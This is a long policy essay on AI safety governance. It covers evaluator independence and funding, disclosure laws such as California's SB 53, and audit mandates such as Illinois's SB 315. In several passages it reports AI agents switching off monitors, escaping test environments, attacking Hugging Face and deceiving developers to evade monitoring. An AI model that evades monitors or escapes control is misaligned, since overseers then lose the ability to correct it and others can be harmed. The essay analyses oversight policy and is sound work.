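Central payment is easy to apply to AI evaluation. If a fund paid Larch's evaluator the same fee whatever she found, she would have less reason to please Larch.

Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test the most advanced models, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation. An agency could assign Larch an evaluator for three years, for example. Choosing the evaluator at random would still achieve little if only two organisations were qualified.

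Repeat measurements could be more exact than in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while Larch can save a checkpoint and its logs for a second team. That team would need the same access as the first, which gives Larch another chance to refuse. Two good teams may also get different results because they chose different tests, so a difference would not prove that either was careless.

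Paying an evaluator for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare his with, and nobody knows the true chance that a model will cause a disaster. A checker could instead plant problems, for example by adding to Larch's logs ten false records of an agent switching off its monitor, and pay the evaluator according to how many he finds. This would reward careful searching for known problems, but it would give little evidence of whether he can recognise a danger nobody has thought of.

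The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit, and anyone with the right equipment could measure whether a plant met it. The colleges could check an auditor's number against their own, and the regulator knew which plants to punish. Suppose Larch promises not to release a model that "significantly increases" the risk of cyberattack. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with Larch can call an increase moderate, and nobody could prove her wrong by measuring it.

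AI evaluators can measure narrower things, such as how often a model disables its monitor in a fixed set of trials. A law or contract could limit that rate. Larch could then train its model to pass those trials, so evaluators would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly. Even honest evaluators would change little if exceeding the limit had no consequences, as happened with the moderately dirty plants in Gujarat.

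### What changed after Enron

Financial auditors face the same conflict with much more money at stake. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron had been hiding debts outside its published accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after the firm's staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

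Enron paid Andersen $52 million, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen could have afforded to lose the client. The partners who ran the account depended on it far more. An audit firm's size doesn't guarantee its independence, because the people who write the report may have much more to lose than the firm does.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It makes independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also requires the lead partner to change every five years. If someone on the audit team takes a top finance job at the client without waiting a year, the firm cannot audit that client for a time.

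The law also created a supervisor for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, and that Congress rejected the idea.

Later evidence suggests that the supervision helped. Some countries refused to let the American board inspect their firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would be.

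Supervision hasn't made audits reliable, though. In nearly half of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately inspects many riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

### Evaluators who refuse payment

Several AI evaluators take no money from developers, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR relies on donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An evaluator can accept free tokens and stay independent if it could afford to buy them elsewhere, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

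A recent METR study shows how much control a developer keeps over an evaluation it doesn't pay for. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier.

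METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of support is missing.

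Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of what makes its research faster would help its rivals. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so the report could affect how investors valued it. No outsider can check whether Anthropic redacted more or less than secrecy required. By refusing payment, METR made its conclusions more credible, but it still had no power to publish the evidence behind them.

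Donations can also tie an evaluator to a developer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to people who work for or have invested in Anthropic. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. That addresses the claim that Anthropic pays METR, but a donor can hold shares in a developer without being one of its executives. An evaluator could address this by publishing its large donors' names and their stakes in AI companies.

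Evaluators' own shares in the company are a simpler problem. If Larch's evaluator owns $200,000 of its stock and an honest but harsh report would cut the share price by 10%, writing that report would cost her $20,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the condition on operational dependence would be hard for any embedded evaluator to meet, because she works on the developer's premises with its equipment.

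### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture has more extensive commercial ties to Anthropic, the company it evaluates. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that Claude is dangerous could therefore hurt both Accenture's sales and its relationship with Anthropic.

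The September open letter, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, also calls for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the signatories want evaluators that are not owned or governed by AI developers, do no other significant business with them, and accept no payment or reward that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, but no public evidence suggests that its pay depends on its findings.

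Anthropic argues in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. Anthropic also points out that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It says it will pay Accenture itself for now because the work is urgent and important, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

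Anthropic is right that its models would get less scrutiny if it waited for a perfect funding system. That explains why it pays its evaluator, but not why it chose an existing business partner. Accenture can hire people faster than a small non-profit and would survive losing Anthropic as a client. But Arthur Andersen was also large enough to survive losing Enron, and it still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

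If Accenture continues to do both kinds of work, it could at least separate them. The people who evaluate Claude would have no part in selling it, and their pay and promotion would not depend on the joint business. This would reduce the pressure on individual evaluators, but Accenture's executives would still be responsible for both. Sarbanes-Oxley was stricter and barred auditors from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit.

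### Jobs, disclosure and AEF-1

Evaluators may also hope to work for the developer one day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a company she has examined, which removes the prospect of an immediate reward. Former employees would also have to wait before auditing their old employer, which stops them from judging systems they helped build.

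AI evaluation needs people who understand advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers. If auditors had to wait two years before taking a job at a developer, a good researcher might stay out of auditing. A shorter wait, covering only companies the auditor has recently examined, would keep most of the benefit and exclude fewer people.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and companies to use standard contract terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if developers accepted more auditing. This is a reason to examine their proposals carefully, though stricter conflict-of-interest rules would also apply to their own organisations.

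The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator reported against the same standard, readers could compare contracts and notice when one developer allowed much less than another. But a standard that evaluators adopt voluntarily can't make a developer accept its conditions.

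It also matters who judges whether an evaluator has a conflict of interest. Before the Transluce pilot, OpenAI can screen the staff for conflicts and for security and confidentiality problems. A developer has good reason to keep out someone who might pass secrets to a rival. But Larch could use the same power to reject a persistent critic, so an independent body would be a better judge of such cases.

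### Who could pay instead

Evaluation organizations are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR has six people inside Anthropic, while Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation with Accenture over five years, or $200 million a year. If one evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including computing, $200 million would pay for 400 of them. Tom's Guide repeats a film's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on AI safety. The categories are loose, but few people dispute that the imbalance is large.

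A small evaluator can't examine everything, so it concentrates on what the developer makes easy to see. It also can't easily replace free computing, such as the model use that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. An evaluator with its own budget could turn down such offers and keep working after a dispute with the developer.

The table compares ways to pay for evaluation and to choose who does it.

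| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Donations | Foundations and individuals | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors may have ties, and money may run short |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Several developers | The fund's board, if developers agree | A large contributor can leave |
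| Levy | Developers, because the law requires it | Whoever the law names | A legislature has to pass it |
| State assignment | A levy, taxes or the developer | A public agency | The agency may face political pressure or lack expertise |

A voluntary pooled fund is the easiest improvement on direct contracts because developers could start one without a new law. Each developer would pay into the fund instead of paying its own evaluator. But if Larch supplied 40% of the money and threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund's board would have to choose between standing by the report and protecting its staff's jobs.

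A levy removes that threat because Larch can't stop paying. If the largest developers together spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, as much as Anthropic's planned annual investment with Accenture. Companies could still press legislators to lower the rate, so the evaluators would be safer if their funding were fixed for several years.

Neither method stops Larch from choosing a lenient evaluator. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where central payment alone would have let plants choose a favourable auditor. Random assignment alone would have failed if the fee was too low to pay for proper measurements, and without re-checks an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still invented the numbers.

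If the state assigned evaluators, Larch could not choose its own, but this depends on officials wanting an honest evaluation. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to NDTV, so its officials might assign undemanding evaluators. An agency could limit this risk by drawing evaluators at random from a public list of qualified organisations. A longer list would also help prevent a handful of bodies from controlling oversight, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against.

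Someone would also have to decide who gets onto the list. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. An evaluator who could lose her accreditation for a dishonest report would have a reason to report honestly even if it displeased the developer. In the EU, the AI Office has begun work on independence requirements for outside evaluators, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on them in July.

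## Requiring developers to disclose

Even an accredited evaluator with no conflict of interest can publish only what her contract with the developer allows. A disclosure law takes away some of that control by requiring the developer to publish certain documents or send them to a government office.

### How a disclosure duty changes conduct

Suppose Larch, an AI developer, promises on its website that outside testers will attack the safeguards of every new model before release. One launch is running late, and the testing would take three more weeks. If no law applies, Larch can skip the tests without telling anyone.

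California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes it harder for Larch to skip the tests. Larch has to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and each time it releases a model, it has to publish a report that covers how far outside evaluators were involved. If Larch says it skipped the tests, it admits breaking its own framework. If it doesn't mention them, the report is incomplete, and if it claims they took place, it has made a false statement. Larch risks a penalty in all three cases and can avoid one only by running the tests.

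The report also helps people who have no legal powers. A bank choosing between Larch and a rival can compare what each company tested. A journalist can ask why Larch's testers had four days when the rival's had twenty, and so can an investor deciding whether to buy shares. Larch's chief executive may still think the tests are a waste of time, but skipping them now risks losing customers and investors.

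For this to work, Larch's promise has to be specific enough that people could tell whether Larch had broken it. Someone also has to find out that Larch broke it, and then be able to sue or take their business elsewhere.

### Who has to file what

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties and are the only ones subject to the act's civil penalties. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of SB 53's wording.

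The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation since August 2025. It adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a more detailed version of these duties.

The table sets out the main filings for a large developer.

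| Filing | California | New York | EU, for developers that sign the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public. The developer reviews it yearly and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The same | Goes to the AI Office. The developer publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Report on a new model | Public, no later than release | The same | Goes to the AI Office by release, with a public summary on the same condition |
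| Risks from internal use | A confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | A confidential summary to a new state office every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | No separate filing |
| Serious incidents | Confidential, within 15 days of discovery | Confidential, within 72 hours | To the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

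Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, developers have to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information to companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of their training data.

The California and New York laws require a developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of internal use. California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" these topics. New York's law requires a description "in detail", which gives a prosecutor a slightly stronger case against a framework that contains very little.

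Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and they don't need approval first. But they have to explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later discover that a developer had hidden an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret.

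Some developers reject even this kind of bargain. When another California law required AI companies to describe their training data, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that its datasets were valuable because they were secret.

### What happens to the confidential filings

The public may never see the documents that matter most for unreleased models, because both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. The exemption has a good reason: a report that explains how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack. But customers and journalists can't react to the reports without access to them, so the reports' effect depends entirely on the officials who receive them.

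SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports. It requires the office only to keep the internal-use summaries secure, and gives it no power to stop a model's use. From January 2027, the office will report each year to the legislature and governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and combined form. A hospital could learn from the report that three serious incidents had happened, but not whether its own supplier was responsible.

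New York is setting up a specialised office within its Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay its costs. The office can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, including the attorney general. It can also write new reporting rules without returning to the legislature. Specialist staff should learn more from a technical summary than an emergency agency would, if the state can hire them.

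### How large the penalties are

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, for up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, Larch was $60 million better off releasing a flawed model than fixing it first. If Larch's chief executive cared only about fines and was certain to be caught, California would have to prove 61 violations to change her decision. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so the attorney general could try to count each misleading statement separately.

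New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it would take 21 violations for the maximum penalties to exceed Larch's gain. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, under which three violations would have been enough. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators also weakened their law after technology companies lobbied them. Developers can influence a disclosure law's requirements and penalties, even though the law doesn't need their agreement to bind them.

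If a court found that Larch had lied about its safeguards, the bank and hospitals that buy from it might cancel contracts worth far more than the $1 million fine. Disclosure penalties this small probably work mainly by making such findings possible.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: injury or death after a model's weights are stolen or altered, injury or death after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that becomes real. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk,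 unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the disclosure or enforcement rules in California's AI law, according to Politico's reporting, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The agents hurt nobody. A prosecutor could argue that they deceived OpenAI, but would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

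The EU Code comes closer to covering such an attack, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that a developer puts on the EU market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models.

A duty to report the agents' first escape might have done more than a duty to report the attack, since OpenAI admitted its role in the attack within days. OpenAI employees noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet. With a 15-day deadline, state officials would have heard about it in June, about a month before the attack. They could have asked questions that forced OpenAI's leaders to find out what the message board was for, though they could not have ordered the company to stop testing.

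OpenAI might still have missed the deadline, because the leaders who handled the related security problem in July did not know about the board. New York's rule deals with this better because its 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, even if nobody there has formally called it one.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Its proposal covered conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but apparently not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitors. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.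 That is a reason to examine the details closely, but rivals that train dangerous models should face the same duty anyway.

California's attorney general has since learned more by investigating. According to his complaint, OpenAI supplied the count of more than 80 losses of control. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state still wants answers to detailed questions about these incidents. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

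### What developers have published so far

The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a rough picture of how much developers disclosed before SB 53 applied. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere scored companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because of new questions and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

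Safety frameworks scored even lower. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve would have reached 52%. Most frameworks didn't put a number on the risk the company would accept or name a level of danger at which it would stop development. Both sets of scores measure what companies write down, and a company can behave more or less carefully than its documents suggest.

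Critics had already got some developers to publish more. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release experimental, and published a short one about three weeks later, after complaints. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a report and published one in August, after public criticism. Both companies may have planned to publish reports anyway. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it, although they may still argue about whether an "experimental" model counts as released. The law exempts models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation.

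In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 after comparing OpenAI's framework with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required safeguards to prevent models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, but the Midas Project said the company had apparently released it without those safeguards.

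OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in its report on the model.

Disclosure let the Midas Project, a small group with no access to OpenAI's systems, make a specific accusation that OpenAI had to answer. SB 53 added a penalty to the embarrassment of breaking the framework. But the Midas Project could not itself sue for that penalty, and ambiguous wording gives a developer a ready defence.

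### Evidence from restaurants and mines

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety, but governments have required disclosure in other industries for decades. The best-known study concerns Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose afterward. Revenue grew by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

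The last of these findings has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness there was bound to fall. It fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Higher inspection scores may therefore have done little for diners' health, and better results on AI developers' tests may likewise not mean that their systems are safer.

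A study of American mines provides firmer evidence that disclosure can make people safer. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report. Injuries fell by 13% and citations for safety violations by 11%. Output per worker also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests the companies gave up some production for safety.

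The two groups of mines differ in other ways, but both faced the same safety inspectors and had followed similar trends beforehand. The law disclosed no new information, so the improvement probably came from showing investors the records in financial reports they already read, and no one had to persuade mine owners that their mines were dangerous.

Several conditions that helped disclosure work in the mines are missing in AI. Government inspectors wrote the citations, so owners had less room to make their records look better. The reports used the same counts of injuries and violations for every company, so investors could easily see which mine was worse. An AI developer runs most of its own tests, chooses its own thresholds and describes the results in a long document that few customers will read. There have also been too few AI catastrophes for a count of them to be useful.

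Legislators could copy some of these conditions. They could require a developer that sells shares to list in its annual report how many times its agents escaped a test environment and how long each escape lasted. Investors would then see the same figures for every such developer. A careful developer might look worse at first because its monitors caught more escapes, so the report would also have to explain how the developer looks for them.

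### Whether disclosure rewards saying less

Some people worry that disclosure laws punish the developers who promise most. If Larch promises in its framework to give every model 20 days of outside testing and gives one only 15, it has broken the law. A rival that promises "appropriate" testing can give its model two days and argue that it complied. A sensible lawyer would advise Larch to copy the rival's wording.

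Economists have an argument that developers will disclose without being required to. Suppose five developers have monitors that catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of misbehaviour. If nobody publishes a figure, customers assume that each monitor catches the average, 70%. The two best developers gain by publishing. Customers then assume 60% for the remaining three, so the developer at 70% publishes too, followed by the one at 60%. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can guess that its monitor is the worst.

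This works only if customers notice when developers withhold information and can trust the figures they publish. Neither is true of most AI buyers, and an average transparency score of 40 suggests that withholding information hasn't hurt developers much.

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the worry about liability, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and it had already separated its promises from its legal duties. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI similarly separated the two with its Frontier Governance Framework.

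A developer with two documents can keep its ambitious promises in the voluntary one and put only commitments that are safer to make in the one it can be fined for breaking. It then has less reason to delete the ambitious promises, but those promises have less legal force. A deliberately false statement in the voluntary document could still break the rule against misleading people about catastrophic risk.

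The worry also overstates how much SB 53 is to blame for vague frameworks, since the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded were already vague before the penalties applied. The law at least stops a developer from ignoring a topic altogether, and requires it to publish its reasons when it weakens its framework. To find out whether the penalties have made frameworks vaguer, someone would have to grade the 2026 versions against the same 65 criteria.

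The objection is strongest for promises about the future, because a developer chooses how much to promise, and much weaker for facts about the past. If a law requires Larch to publish how many days its outside testers had, Larch can't write "appropriate" instead of "15". Similar rules could cover the number of access requests Larch refused or the hours its monitors were switched off.

New York's office can consider new reporting and publication requirements, including for information about what happened after a critical incident. Congress may go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require disclosure about AI systems that help build new models. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict.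 The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that none of the federal proposals for mandatory safety rules has become law yet.

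## Requiring independent audits

Under a disclosure law, the developer still writes its own report. If Larch, a hypothetical developer, reports that its monitors caught every agent that misbehaved in testing, readers have to take Larch's word for it. An audit mandate gives an outside auditor the right to see the evidence and a duty to report on it.

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits start only in 2028. Until then, the best evidence on audit mandates comes from those covering hiring software in New York City and large online platforms in the EU.

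### Enforcing a promise without raising it

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the auditor checks whether it did. The act lists ten topics that the framework has to cover, much as California's SB 53 does, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

Suppose Larch promises that its engineers won't use a new model until its monitors catch 95% of planted misbehaviour. The auditor reports that engineers got the model when the monitors were catching only 80%, so the attorney general can sue. The next year Larch lowers its promise to 75% and publishes its reasons within 30 days, as the act requires. The monitors still catch 80%, so Larch is no safer than before, but the auditor now reports that it complied.

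An audit against a developer's own framework can enforce the developer's promises but can't make those promises stricter. Enforcement is still useful. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards, it had only public documents to rely on, whereas an auditor could have checked which safeguards were running. But an auditor could not have made OpenAI's ambiguous wording stricter or stopped Anthropic from deleting its pledge to pause.

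Strengthening a developer's promises requires an outsider to judge whether they are good enough. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), would have a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce write minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. It would also require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their protections are adequate. The bill also includes a yearly compliance audit like Illinois's.

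### Which developers the mandates cover

Illinois requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold, but its compliance audit applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its stricter assessment starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

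Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A company that spent $4 billion a year on research and sold nothing could train a dangerous model before it had any customers. Anthropic's version would cover that company because of its research budget, while SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act would not require it to have an audit.

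Computing thresholds also become outdated. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from gradual expansion of the rules, but officials could not extend the rules to equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power.

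### Who audits, and what they can see

Under SB 315, Larch chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, Larch can't make her fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count. The act also lacks the random assignment of auditors that helped in Gujarat.

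The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of what Larch has published. Larch can require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. The FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems, which could matter more than the documents, since an engineer might remember that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend even if nobody wrote it down.

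No law can list every log an auditor might need, so auditors also need a way to respond when a developer refuses to provide one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the developer, as financial auditors may do when a company withholds records. The FRONTIER Act would require the licensed organisations to describe any material limit on their access. Both measures would make it harder for the developer to benefit from withholding a log, although the auditor still wouldn't get to see it.

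California has focused on the auditors themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under the law, the state must set up a framework for qualifying and designating independent verification organisations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

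The two laws could make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, but they do not appear to require developers to hire one. Illinois requires an audit but does not license anyone to perform it. A developer subject to SB 315 could choose an auditor from California's registry, but does not have to.

### What happens to the report

The table compares the Illinois law with the two federal proposals. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

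| Choice | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | In committee in the House | Early private draft |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Compliance with the developer's framework and, for the largest developers, whether protections are adequate | The developer and its models |
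| How often | Yearly | Yearly for compliance, and at least every six months for adequacy | Regularly |
| Who may audit | Any competent third party without a financial interest | The same for compliance, but only licensed organisations for adequacy | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The public, with redactions. Federal officials can see full adequacy reports | – |
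| Imminent danger | No special duty on the auditor | Licensed organisations tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours | Evaluators tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours |
| Penalties and orders | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Up to $1 million per violation per day, court orders, and emergency suspension of a model | A federal judge can halt a model at the department's request |

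An Illinois auditor reports to Larch, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy that Larch itself has redacted. If the attorney general asks for the report, the act entitles him only to the redacted version. He might get the rest through an investigation, but he would first need some reason to suspect that the missing passages mattered. The audit clause also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a slow audit could cover models that Larch had already replaced.

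Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed organisations would send each adequacy report to Larch and the under secretary at the same time, so Larch couldn't soften it first. Larch would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether that response is enough. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was wrong, the organisation would have to report it within a week of reaching that conclusion.

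The 72-hour rules go further than any of the voluntary agreements described earlier. Transluce can't publish its results about OpenAI's internal-only models, but an auditor under either federal proposal would be legally required to warn the government if such a model was dangerous enough, even without the developer's permission. Both proposals set the threshold at harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has reached that scale, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have triggered the rule.

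Most unfavorable audit reports will describe something less dramatic, such as a weak monitor. In Illinois, Larch could face a fine if the weakness violated its own framework. The FRONTIER Act's fines would grow much faster, because each day of a breach counts as a separate violation. If Larch violated its framework by releasing a flawed model and the breach lasted 61 days, the maximum fine would exceed the $60 million Larch gained by skipping the repair.

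A finding that Larch's protections are inadequate has less certain consequences. The FRONTIER Act would fine Larch for refusing access or failing to respond to the report, but its list of violations doesn't include rejecting the recommended repair. The under secretary would decide later, by regulation, when repairs become compulsory. Until then, Larch could explain why it disagreed and continue without making the repair, as long as the danger was not imminent.

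The auditor would also face little risk of a lawsuit. The bill protects licensed organisations from claims over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct, and the victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to attract auditors, since insurers might refuse to cover a catastrophe, but it leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

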